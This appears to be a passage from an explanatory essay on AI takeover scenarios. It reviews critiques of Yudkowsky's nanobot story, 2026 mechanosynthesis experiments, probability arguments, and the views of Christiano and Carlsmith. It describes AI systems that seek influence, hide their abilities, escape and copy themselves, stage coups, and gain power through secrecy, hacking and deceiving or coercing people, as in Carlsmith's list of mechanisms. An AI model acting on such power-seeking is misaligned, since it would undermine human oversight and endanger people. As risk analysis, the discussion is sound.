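Moriarty said that "we are a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. IBM researchers had used a probe to spell out their company's initials in xenon atoms 33 years earlier, but nobody had yet used one to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it came at all. Advocates had a poor record of predicting when it would arrive. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected it by 2010.

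Titotal wasn't alone in thinking advanced nanotechnology was remote. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* is by someone with a relevant doctorate who had done about nine months of full-time work on the subject. It gives a "wild guess" of a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives within a couple of decades. That guess assumes that no transformative AI arrives first, so it excludes the case that worries Yudkowsky.

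None of this made the research foolish. Titotal called it a good-faith attempt at a very difficult problem and said it had been unfair to accuse Drexler of pseudoscience. The word "ridiculous" fits the timetable in Yudkowsky's story much better than it fits the science the story drew on.

### Could such machines live outdoors?

Even if someone could build a nanobot in a laboratory, it would have to survive outside. In April 2023 the blogger bhauth reviewed the ways such machines might differ from living cells and argued that each was impossible, useless, or something cells already do.

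Small objects stick together far more strongly for their size than large ones do, so a nanobot's internal moving parts would clump without a liquid between them. Water is by far the best liquid for this, but using it would make the machine more like a cell. A vacuum would be worse than a dry interior full of gas, because some gas would leak in whenever the machine took in raw material, and pumping it out would use too much energy.

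Diamond is also hard to build at ordinary temperatures, because it requires very reactive ingredients that survive only in a high vacuum and would wreck any enzyme-like machinery used to make them. There is no known way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature either, so Bhauth asked how a machine with a diamond shell would open it to reproduce.

The main objection from bhauth was that molecules are hard to position precisely. Advocates imagine something like a 3D printer, with a rigid arm that puts each piece exactly where it belongs, but at room temperature everything on this scale shakes violently. Catalysts that drive difficult reactions also can't be perfectly stiff, because they need to grip a molecule and change shape. If the machine needs flexible enzymes to make its fuel and ingredients, it also needs something like a ribosome to make the enzymes. It would then have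 most of the parts of a living cell, and its rigid arms would be useful only for building more rigid arms.

Some of bhauth's readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that the simulated carbon-placing tools look nothing like enzymes, and complained that the post made so many points so quickly that only an expert could check them all. Another suggested using engineered organisms for the multiplying, since they do it quickly (the bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes), and dry machines for making the few valuable things that biology can't.

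Most of bhauth's objections don't apply to a nanofactory on a bench, inside a vacuum chamber and powered from the wall. They do apply to Yudkowsky's bacteria, which have to live in the open air and in human blood, so the objections are strongest against the part of the scenario that kills people. Bhauth still said that a superintelligence might have other ways to take over societies or kill most of humanity.

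### What happened in the laboratory in 2026

In 2023 titotal judged research on diamondoid mechanosynthesis to be "fairly dead". It had almost disappeared from the literature after 2013, but it had continued inside a company. According to a researcher's biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, he joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 alongside Freitas and Merkle, two of the best-known advocates of diamondoid nanotechnology. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies, of Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle both co-wrote the papers that the company released in 2026.

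The company began by removing atoms. Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) describes how a molecular tool pulls a single hydrogen atom off a silicon surface. When the tool is farther away, the atom faces a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. At a critical separation the barrier vanishes, and the atom crosses to the tool without needing heat or voltage. This transfer demonstrated the basic idea of mechanosynthesis.

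In May, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported carrying out the task that titotal had picked out, but on an easier surface. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* describes how they placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon at 4 kelvin, about −269 °C. Tall tool molecules stood on one piece of silicon, and the researchers moved a second, flat-topped piece, which served as the building site, towards them. The molecule that delivered the carbon also formed the image of the site, which partly answers Moriarty's old question about how one tool would find another.

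1. The site had a coat of hydrogen atoms. The researchers removed two of them with voltage pulses, which left two reactive spots on either side of a shallow trough.
2. They stripped off the iodine atom that had kept the tool's carbon pair from reacting too early.
3. They switched off the voltage and brought the two pieces together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt and taking an image after every one, until the image changed.
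4. As they drew the pieces apart, the bond between the carbon and the tool broke. The loose end of the carbon pair then swung over and bonded to the other reactive spot.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). Earlier methods could make related carbon structures (Future Timeline, 2026), but they depended on molecules landing and reacting at random. Cowie and colleagues arranged nine pairs in an X. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before.

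The carbon nearly always stayed on the surface when the tool withdrew, which is surprising given the bond energies. Cowie and colleagues calculated that it takes 5.200 electronvolts to break the carbon–germanium bond on the tool and 5.139 to break the carbon–silicon bond on the surface. From these numbers alone, one would expect the carbon to come back up with the tool at least half the time, which was titotal's worry about diamond. A fuller simulation of the approach and withdrawal did predict the right result.

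Surface preparation made a large difference. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coat, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others it tore out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the cargo more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 kelvin.

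Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic commentary, presents these results as beginning to resolve the dispute between Drexler and Smalley over mechanical control of chemical reactions. The evidence now favours Drexler on that narrow question. It has also superseded titotal's claim that depositing "one measly dimer" had turned out to be too hard.

These experiments don't bring diamondoid bacteria much closer. Nobody built anything on diamond or out of it, and the only diamondoid involved was the tool, whose body is an adamantane cage with a germanium atom at one corner. The X contains 18 carbon atoms, while the Nanofactory Collaboration expects a complex medical nanorobot to contain many billions.

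Errors also pile up. Making two four-carbon chains side by side took four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the chance of getting all four right the first time was about 70%. At 93% per step, the chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake is roughly one in a thousand. Operators can undo some mistakes, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom that one of their steps had left behind, but a factory would have to correct mistakes constantly and without supervision.

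Both papers are preprints from a company that hopes to sell the technique, and Blue and colleagues treat their underlying data as the company's intellectual property. AI seems to have played little part in the work. The only AI tool they acknowledge is Microsoft Copilot, which they used to imitate peer reviewers' comments.

### What a million superintelligences could do

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then at OpenAI, accepted in a reply to titotal's post that ordinary human science would probably not deliver atomically precise manufacturing in our lifetimes. But he thought the main question, which the post had missed, was whether a million superintelligences could work it out in a few years or less.

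Both men of the argument put rough numbers on their beliefs, and neither claimed much precision for them.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying, general-purpose diamondoid factory possible at all? | About 80% | 0–10% |
| Is something of the kind possible in any material? | About 95% | Over 95% for something that copies itself and outdoes bacteria, but perhaps not by much |
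| Will superintelligences build some very powerful nanofactory? | About 50% | Probably not within a few years |
| Will it be diamondoid? | About 5% | No figure |

Kokotajlo, the most prominent defender of the scenario in the thread, gave the mocked diamondoid version only a 5% chance of ever existing. He expected AIs to use some other material that was good enough and easier to work with.

Changing the material has a drawback, however. Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that advocates liked diamondoid because it was supposed to be stiff enough to put atoms exactly where they should go. In softer materials, parts drift, each step succeeds only some of the time, and the machine needs ways to repair and recycle itself, which makes it much more like ordinary life. A superintelligence might still design a terrible organism, but that would be a biological scenario.

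The two agreed that a galaxy full of superintelligences with a million years to work could almost certainly build whatever is possible. From there, Kokotajlo asked how much computing power and how many clever ideas and experiments nanotechnology would need. Nobody knows, so he spread his guesses over many powers of ten. A million superintelligences could do far more research than humanity has done so far, and he thought there was about an even chance that this would be enough.

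Titotal thought the galaxy was a misleading place to start, because the Earth has limited computers and laboratories, and somebody would have to build more. An AI learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute. But a high-quality quantum chemistry simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer and is still only approximate, so someone has to check it in a laboratory, where people order parts, prepare samples and try to work out what went wrong last time. An AI that relied on human technicians would work at human speed, and to replace them it would first need an automated laboratory, which humans would have to build. Titotal expected that to take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought it might take less than a year, given a million superintelligences and an obedient nation of human helpers.

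The Ottawa experiments give some support to each of them. The same tool succeeded 54% of the time on one silicon surface and 93% on another, and Blue and colleagues say the outcome was hard to predict because the bond energies were so closely matched and their model was limited. This is the sort of experimental bottleneck titotal meant. But a company with a few dozen researchers got past a step that had looked hopeless in 2023, and a far more capable workforce would presumably get past more such steps.

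Kokotajlo also argued from history that titotal's reasoning, applied in 1600, would have ruled out cars, aircraft and films. Titotal answered that someone who said in 1600 that flying machines were at least a century away would have been right. Kokotajlo replied that a person judging by the slow progress of that time would have said five thousand years. His reply is a fair warning against treating titotal's 60-year guess as a forecast for a world with superintelligence, and titotal had offered the guess only for the current rate of research.

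The obedient nation is a bigger problem for the nanobot story than any of the chemistry. Titotal asked whether someone in it would tip off the outside world, and why the AIs would need nanotechnology if they had some form of mind control to prevent that. Kokotajlo answered that he had never assumed the AIs would build nanotechnology in secret or before they took over. That makes his 50% easier to believe, but titotal pointed out that a technology AIs can invent only after defeating humanity can't explain how they would defeat it. Kokotajlo had made a similar point in his first comment, writing that if nanotechnology took superintelligences ten years or more to develop, they would probably have better ways of taking over the world.

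### How much should belief in a takeover fall?

Suppose that the nanobots can't work. Readers of titotal's post on LessWrong disagreed about what should follow.

One commenter imagined that Alice repeatedly says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert on steel and heat, shows that the boilers are fine. Alice answers that the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter said that she may be right, but that her listeners should now be somewhat less confident in her prediction, particularly if she founded the group that keeps warning about the ship.

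Another reader objected that the original theory was sabotage, and that exploding boilers were only one possible answer when people kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. Someone else rewrote the nanobot passage of *AGI Ruin* with the saboteur as MacGyver, the television hero who can escape from anything using household objects. If MacGyver is aboard and wants to sink the ship, a flaw in one of his plans hardly matters. The first commenter replied that if ten of the clearest plans all turned out not to work, everyone should lose some confidence, so a single failure should also lower confidence a little.

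Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that an AI has two independent routes to a takeover: nanobots, with a 0.3 chance of working, and another route with a 0.5 chance. The chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the chance that at least one works is 0.65. If nanobots turn out to be impossible, the chance of a takeover falls to 0.5. It drops by 0.15 rather than 0.3 because in half the cases where nanobots would have worked, the other route would have worked too.

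With more routes, a single failure matters even less. Ten independent routes with a 0.3 chance each give a combined chance of about 97%, and losing one of them lowers it to about 96%. After nine have failed, it is 30%. Both sides of the argument about the ship can therefore be right, because the odds barely change when one plan fails but fall a great deal when most of them do.

But Yudkowsky's routes aren't independent, because nearly all of them assume that a great enough intelligence can do astonishing things in the physical world, quickly and with little trial and error. Suppose this assumption is true in 60 of 100 equally likely futures. In those 60, nanobots work half the time and the other route works five times out of six. In the remaining 40, neither works. The separate chances are still 0.3 and 0.5, but at least one route works in only 55 futures, because the successes overlap more.

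If we learn only that the nanobots fail, we can rule out the 30 futures in which they would have worked, which leaves 70. The other route works in 25 of those, so the chance of a takeover drops from 55% to about 36%. The drop is larger than before because the failure is also evidence against the assumption. Intelligence can do what Yudkowsky expects in only 30 of the remaining 70 futures.

If the nanobots fail for a reason unrelated to the assumption, we should still give the assumption a 60% probability. The other route's probability stays at 50%, so the overall probability falls only slightly.

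| Illustrative case | Chance of takeover before | After nanobots fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent routes | 65% | 50% |
| Shared assumption, and the failure counts against it | 55% | 36% |
| Shared assumption, and the failure is unrelated to it | 55% | 50% |

The reason the nanobots would fail matters, because some of the critics' objections apply mainly to nanobots and others extend to other AI risk scenarios. The difficulties of imaging diamond and of working with tools that stick to each other are mostly specific to that technology, so they should hardly change anyone's mind about whether an AI could persuade a general to stage a coup. Titotal's argument that experiments take time, however clever the experimenter, applies more widely. An AI that designs a new pathogen would also need somebody to grow and test it. The argument applies less to hacking and persuasion, since an AI can practise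 both without a laboratory.

If the mockery was right about the chemistry, it also weakens some versions of the prediction more than others. One commenter remarked that easy nanotechnology is central to the story in which everyone dies without warning and nobody fights back. Without it, an AI might still win, but it would probably need longer and have to use people and machines that others could notice. Someone who was 90% sure of that sudden outcome should lower their estimate by more than someone who only thought that AIs might prevail somehow.

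Jessica Wen, who had studied materials science, told titotal that she would like to see a similar analysis of other ways AI might cause doom very soon, and would be surprised if nanobots were the only one to fail on engineering grounds. Kokotajlo wanted those studies too, but thought she was drawing the wrong lesson. He said that Yudkowsky had been an amateur making a first guess, and that people in the nineteenth century could have predicted aircraft without being able to say how to build one. This defends the general claim about AI doom quite well, but it means giving up the nanobot example as evidence, because a guess whose failure barely weakens the claim can't have supported it much when it seemed plausible.

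## Why did Paul Christiano's scenarios leave nanobots out?

Paul Christiano's scenarios did not use nanobots, so he had no such example to replace. He led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions, left in 2021, and then ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In his takeover stories, AI systems already operate the companies, police forces and armies, mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually enough that such systems would be everywhere before any of them could invent a nanobot.

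Christiano's best-known scenarios appear in *What failure looks like*, which he posted on LessWrong on 17 March 2019. He began with the "stereotyped image of AI catastrophe", in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thought real failure would probably look different, and he described it in two parts.

### A whimper and a bang

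The first part is about measurement. You can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but you can't use trial and error in the same way to help him decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants. Reducing reported crime differs from preventing crime in a similar way. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that can be measured, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between those goals and what people actually want.

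In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", companies would raise their profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. People would correct the worst of this for a while, until the corrections became too complicated for humans to reason about. Many people would be getting richer, and sensible people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Humans would lose their ability to steer society without being attacked.

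The second part, the "bang", starts from how developers train AI. They search through enormous numbers of possible systems and keep whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because doing its job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that training would produce them by default.

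These systems would behave well for as long as humans could recover from a mass failure. Then a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, would cause a few automated systems to fail. Their failures would make conditions less familiar for the rest, and more would fail. Frightened people would make things worse. Afterwards the influence-seeking systems would still be there, and humans probably couldn't get rid of them.

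Christiano also described a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. He mentioned automated companies, law enforcement, bureaucracies and militaries, but he named no weapon and didn't describe how anyone would die. Yudkowsky had offered one precise story as a lower bound, but Christiano wrote, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely."

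The AI researcher Richard Ngo later returned to Christiano's essay hoping to quote its examples of influence-seeking systems, but found that "it's all very vague". He asked whether the AIs would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate. Ngo had already objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, which would give them reason to police one another. He noted that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that something like it had happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders set up on their own without much coordination.

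Ngo's objection is serious, and it doesn't apply to the nanobot story, where a single AI does everything. Christiano's version needs no new chemistry, but many separate systems would have to turn against humans at about the same time.

### Where the robot armies went

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI risk for many years, complained instead that Christiano's wording misled readers into believing that no robot armies would seize the world. He cited a Vox article whose writer took the first part to be about human irrelevance and the second to be about machines that are good at persuading people.

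Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and he said the second part "really is more like Terminator". He admitted that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he didn't want to dwell on a robot army that could defeat a united humanity, because he thought AIs would have easier ways to win before they were strong enough for that.

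Christiano gave Shulman three reasons for keeping robot armies out of the first part:

- By the time robots are killing everyone, the chance to prevent it is long gone. He expected a reasonable person to react "with incredulity" to the robots, and to put the blame, correctly, on the earlier moment when things got out of control.
- Picturing killer robots makes people underestimate the problem, since they start to think that the hard part is building an AI that doesn't kill anyone.
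- He wanted a description that would be reasonably accurate whatever one thought of his more dramatic expectations about the pace of change.

Christiano's remark about incredulity is the closest he comes in the exchange to anticipating disbelief, and it shows that he considered how a sensible outsider would react to the story. But the remark is about ordinary robots, and he thought the outsider would be partly right. He also kept forecasting a robot takeover, telling Shulman that it would follow the loss of control fairly soon, perhaps within about a year.

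In a reply to Wei Dai, Christiano gave another reason. He wanted to show what failure looks like when events are close to "business as usual", so that readers could separate their objections to the risk itself from their objections to things that would make it worse, such as very fast progress or war. A writer can want this without fearing ridicule, since a reader who rejects Drexler's chemistry may reject the whole argument with it.

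### What he said about nanotechnology

In June 2022 Christiano answered Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a long list of points. Three of the disagreements mention nanotechnology.

In the first, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky often describes AI systems that easily build nanotechnology and overpower humans after a single failure. Christiano agreed that this would happen if somebody were "magically given" an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. He thought it very unlikely in the real world, because by the time AI systems could win with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have killed humans "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. Although he shared Yudkowsky's underlying worry, he also joked that the "cinematic universe" of Yudkowsky's doom stories didn't seem to hold together.

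Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities while it waits for its chance. In the second passage, Christiano replied that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and that training weeds out the systems that don't. He concluded that people would see AIs do something "slightly-less-impressive-looking" before any AI could develop molecular nanotechnology.

The third concerns how an AI would learn to build nanobots. Yudkowsky had argued that developers can't train an AI on millions of safer tasks and then trust it to build nanotechnology. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had the wrong kind of system in mind. Early powerful AIs would probably learn small tasks with quick feedback and combine them in large collaborative projects, with many humans involved at first. Nanotechnology would then come from something like an ordinary research programme that many people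 were watching.

Christiano thought nanobots would come later than other dangerous abilities, and that an AI takeover wouldn't need them. In all three passages he assumed that some AI might eventually build them, and he offered no opinion on Drexler's chemistry.

One of his other disagreements makes this order of events less certain. He suspected, though only "very weakly", that AIs would have more of an edge over humans in research than in manipulating people. If so, a new weapon might arrive before AIs run the armies. His argument would then depend on its other half, that the same research would also have strengthened humans, which would help only if they had used it to defend themselves.

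### Why gradual progress puts AI in charge of armies

In Christiano's scenarios, AI improves step by step and people put each generation to work as soon as it is useful. AI systems can keep accounts, write software, manage factories and fly drones long before any system can design a self-copying machine. A country that refuses to use them falls behind economically and militarily, so most countries use them. By the time AI systems could defeat humanity, humans have already given them the factories and the weapons. An AI doesn't need to email DNA sequences to a laboratory that AIs already run.

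If progress is sudden, a single system goes from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful while the world still looks much like ours. It then needs something like Yudkowsky's nanobots to act on that world. Christiano accepted that speed matters in this way. He wrote in *What failure looks like* that with fast enough progress, his expectations would start to look more like "the caricature", and the same basic problems would occur inside one AI lab instead of across the world.

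In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the gradual path to hiring. He said that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they can't reverse the decision, because by then almost everyone doing anything in the world is an AI that doesn't want them to.

Christiano's gradual scenarios still move quickly. In the 2022 post, he expected the world to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable in years, or possibly months. He also thought there was a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. He put the gap between a world where AI only does research and a world with killer robots everywhere at less than a year. He and Yudkowsky could therefore picture very different weapons even though their disagreement about timing covered a fairly short period.

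### What he told interviewers in 2023

Christiano appeared on Bankless in April 2023, two months after Yudkowsky had told its listeners about diamondoid bacteria. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported his estimate of the odds that AI would take over and leave many or most humans dead. Christiano said people would most likely die after they had deployed AI everywhere, rather than from an AI that comes out of the blue. If all those systems then tried to kill us, he said, "they would definitely kill us". He took it for granted that the systems would have the means, as he had in 2019.

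He was more specific in October, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Asked how an AI would take over a government, he described "one of the less dignified, but maybe more plausible routes", something like a normal coup. In this scenario, AI systems run much of the military, and humans can no longer fight a war without them. If the robots start to misbehave during an invasion, their owners can't simply switch them off, because the other side would still have its robots.

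He also discussed a more cautious world that had kept AI out of its armies. An AI that escaped there could set up on its own, copy itself, and get military equipment or direct humans to use it. He thought the easiest way to start would almost certainly involve human helpers. Some would be fooled or coerced, but others might knowingly accept a takeover if they weren't convinced it would kill them.

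Christiano wasn't convinced of that either. He thought there was about a 50% chance that AIs would kill humans after taking over, and called their incentive to do so quite weak. People might die in a war, from biological weapons, or because industry had destroyed the ecosystems they depend on. But an AI could also take nearly everything humans own, and their ability to fight back, while killing only a small fraction of them. His typical takeover scenario doesn't require killing everybody at once, which is another reason he had little use for nanobots.

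Christiano also told Patel that Yudkowsky doesn't talk much about killer robots because he wants people to understand that never building them would only delay the disaster, perhaps by four months. A listener who hears about robot armies may well decide that the answer is to ban them. Christiano didn't suggest that he or Yudkowsky had chosen their examples for how they would sound.

### Was he avoiding ridicule?

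Christiano's 2019 essay came four years before the mockery of 2023, and his reply to *AGI Ruin* came months before it. He could have seen earlier mockery, such as Ng's and Cegłowski's, and the doubts in *For FAI*, which appeared on the forum where he published. But he mentioned none of this in the essay or in his replies to its critics. The words "stereotyped" and "caricature" suggest that he knew the sudden scenario had an image problem, but he used both while arguing that it was unlikely.

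Christiano didn't switch examples either. The LessWrong reviewer Zack M. Davis called the first part of the 2019 essay a "dark mirror" of a 2013 piece in which Christiano described the whole economy taking off, rather than a single AI. Christiano talked more openly about robot armies after the jokes of 2023 than he had in 2019, when Shulman had to coax him into discussing them. If he had been worried about looking silly, he would probably have talked about them less.

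He also seemed fairly relaxed about sounding strange. In 2022 he complained that people drift towards risks they consider "more realistic and less sci fi", which are much less likely to end in extinction. On Patel's popular podcast, well after most of the mockery, he made an argument at least as odd as diamondoid bacteria. He said an AI might spare humanity because it can't be sure it isn't in a simulation. The humans running the simulation might be testing whether it would murder everyone, and might reward it with a billionth of the universe if it didn't.

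Christiano's forecast of gradual AI progress is enough to explain why his scenarios left out nanobots, even if ridicule had no influence on him. Another reviewer, who examined his disagreements with Yudkowsky in detail, listed the speed of AI progress as one of three main sources. Christiano may also have liked having a story that fewer people would laugh at, but none of his known statements about nanobots suggest this.

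According to a third reviewer, most people working on the problem were closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky on the points where the two disagreed, both when Christiano wrote his 2022 post and afterwards. If that is right, stories about AI-run companies and armies would have become more common in 2023 even if nobody had laughed at the nanobots, as journalists began to interview more people in the field.

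## What did Joe Carlsmith say about examples that feel unreal?

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of an AI takeover without specifying what weapon the AI would use. Two years later he wrote that the risk had long felt unreal to him, and that nanobots were part of the reason. His account is unusually direct evidence that an exotic example can weaken conviction, though it comes from an advocate rather than from someone who ridiculed the scenario.

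### A risk estimate without a weapon

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some powerful kind of work, such as science or military strategy.

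| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
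| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%, his estimate in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%. He was unsure of all the numbers. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

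The means of attack matter mostly in the fifth premise, which concerns whether humans regain control after misaligned systems have already done as much damage as about six Hurricane Katrinas. A reader can estimate this by weighing everything the systems might try against everything people might do to stop them, without settling on one plan. Someone who rejects nanobots should lower the fifth figure only by as much as nanobots had contributed to it. Cutting it from 40% to 30%, for example, would lower the total from about 5% to about 4%.

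The drawback is that no detailed attack scenario supports the 40%. Torres, who complained that nobody had explained how an AI could kill everyone, could make much the same complaint about this premise. But the premise requires less than killing everyone, because people can lose power permanently without all dying.

### Eleven ways to gain power

Carlsmith did describe the means an AI might use, in a list of eleven "mechanisms".

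| Mechanism | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Capability enhancement | Improving its existing abilities or gaining new ones |
| Secrecy | Hiding behind shell companies or impersonating humans |
| Hacking | Stealing money and information, and seizing automated equipment |
| Computing power | Stealing, buying, renting or making it, to run more copies |
| Money | Theft, investment, sales, and influence over rich people |
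| Automated infrastructure | Factories, laboratories, weapons systems, drones, vehicles and power grids |
| Human labour | Paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening people |
| Social influence | Swaying politics, lobbying, weakening institutions, and backing politicians, dictators or terrorists |
| Technology development | Better computers, manufacturing and weapons |
| Coordination | Copies working together more closely than human groups can |
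| Destructive capacity | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, armed drones and robots, new weapons, mass surveillance, and attacks on food, water, air or energy |

The list doesn't mention nanotechnology or building things atom by atom, though a believer could fit them under new types of weaponry or "rapid and precise manufacturing". Carlsmith did single out fast, precise automated manufacturing and general-purpose robots as especially important, because an AI that controlled them would have many more options for what to build. He also mentioned "grey goo", Drexler's runaway replicators, in a footnote explaining how a power-seeking AI differs from a nuclear accident, since radioactive contamination doesn't try to spread. Pathogens, computer viruses and grey goo are closer comparisons, he wrote, because they are built to copy themselves, but they also lack intelligence.

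Carlsmith's list serves nearly the opposite purpose from Yudkowsky's lower-bound story. He wanted to be concrete, but also to show how much might get in an AI's way, since seeking power is easier than getting it. A system that hacks well still has to beat the computer defences of its time, which other AIs may have strengthened. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and new technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which are hard to hide. Titotal made a similar point about experiments two years later, when arguing against nanobots.

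Carlsmith called any such discussion speculative, strange and "science-fiction-y", but he kept the armed robots in his list. He said that a real takeover would probably involve mechanisms that people are in a very poor position to anticipate. He also worried about what disbelief might lead people to do, and predicted that when pandemics are raging or rival nations are gaining power, some decision-makers would set aside "science-fictiony risks" and use dangerous systems anyway.

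### Trying to picture nanobots

Carlsmith described his own disbelief in an essay published on 8 May 2023, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He first heard about AI risk in 2013, from someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*, but the other man didn't laugh.

Carlsmith later read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but couldn't feel it. Nuclear war made him think of flames and charred cities, and pandemics made him think of sores, hazmat suits and body bags. For AI, Carlsmith wrote, "I imagined, um … nano-bots? I wasn't good at imagining nano-bots." He worked at the institute in 2017–18, and late one night he asked a man passing through its kitchen how to picture an AI killing everyone, and the man said "whirling knives".

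Carlsmith then lists diamondoid bacteria, along with the knives, paper clips and "tiny molecular squiggles", as examples that felt unreal to him. The last two are worthless things that a misaligned AI might fill the universe with. Titotal quoted this passage when introducing the investigation of the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". Yudkowsky's first known use of the phrase was in 2021, so Carlsmith was probably applying a newer name to an older feeling. He wrote that nanobots still seemed abstract to him, unlike the dirty car he could see outside his window.

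Like nanobots, robots didn't help make the risk feel real to Carlsmith. He remembered looking at a church and wondering whether he was supposed to imagine robots tearing it apart. His vivid images of pandemics suggest that an engineered plague might have felt more real, because he already knew what one would look like.

### Why a feeling of unreality is weak evidence

Carlsmith had once treated his lack of fear as an important sign that the argument might be wrong, because he thought people's gut feelings can reflect something their reasoning has missed. By 2023 he trusted his gut less.

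Carlsmith gave examples of people who know something is coming but don't feel it. A young man may enlist expecting to lose friends in the war, but not really believe it until he reaches the trenches. Nearly everyone knows they will die, but a doctor's scan can still make it feel like news. He quoted Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, who compared calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. Carlsmith added that when people are heading into something very new, any sufficiently concrete picture of it will predictably be wrong. If he is right, listeners may be correct to doubt a particular weapon yet learn little from that about the danger.

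Carlsmith's own reactions to AI had misled him too. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but the latest ones still startled him when he used them. In April 2023 he read about an experiment in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a world like the computer game *The Sims*, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, though he had learned almost nothing new from the experiment. He would have said a year earlier that such an experiment was very likely, and a friend had told him as much.

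The fact that a claim feels unreal is evidence against it only if false claims feel unreal more often than true ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of false claims about the distant future feel unreal, as do 90% of true ones. Someone who gave a claim a 10% chance of being true should then lower that only to about 9.5% if it feels unreal.

Carlsmith's examples don't establish figures like these, because he chose things that happened or were nearly certain to happen. A fair count would also include predictions that felt unreal and didn't come true. He admitted that ideas requiring people to ignore their gut may bypass important defences, which is close to what Cegłowski had said about strangers in robes. The argument is also weaker support for nanobot scenarios than for AI risk in general. Carlsmith's feelings about language models caught up once he could talk to one, but nobody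 can try out a nanobot, and the chemists' objections to nanobots weren't based on feelings.

### Worrying ahead of time

The essay's title refers to a rule of probability. Your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. If that average is higher than your present estimate, you should raise your estimate now.

Carlsmith illustrated this with GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. But while GPT-6 is still far away, you may not feel how frightened you would be, and guess 20% instead of 50% for the first case, which lowers your estimate to 18%.

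You could lose money this way. Believing the 20%, you might agree that if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, you will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. You expect the ticket to be worth $20. When the time comes you put doom at 50%, and you have to hand over for $30 something you now value at $50. (Carlsmith set aside the problem of collecting the winnings.)

The rule also limits how much more worried you can expect to become. You should never think there is more than a 50% chance that your estimate will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. If your estimate is 1% today and you think it will probably be 2% or higher later, the average of your possible future estimates is already above 1%.

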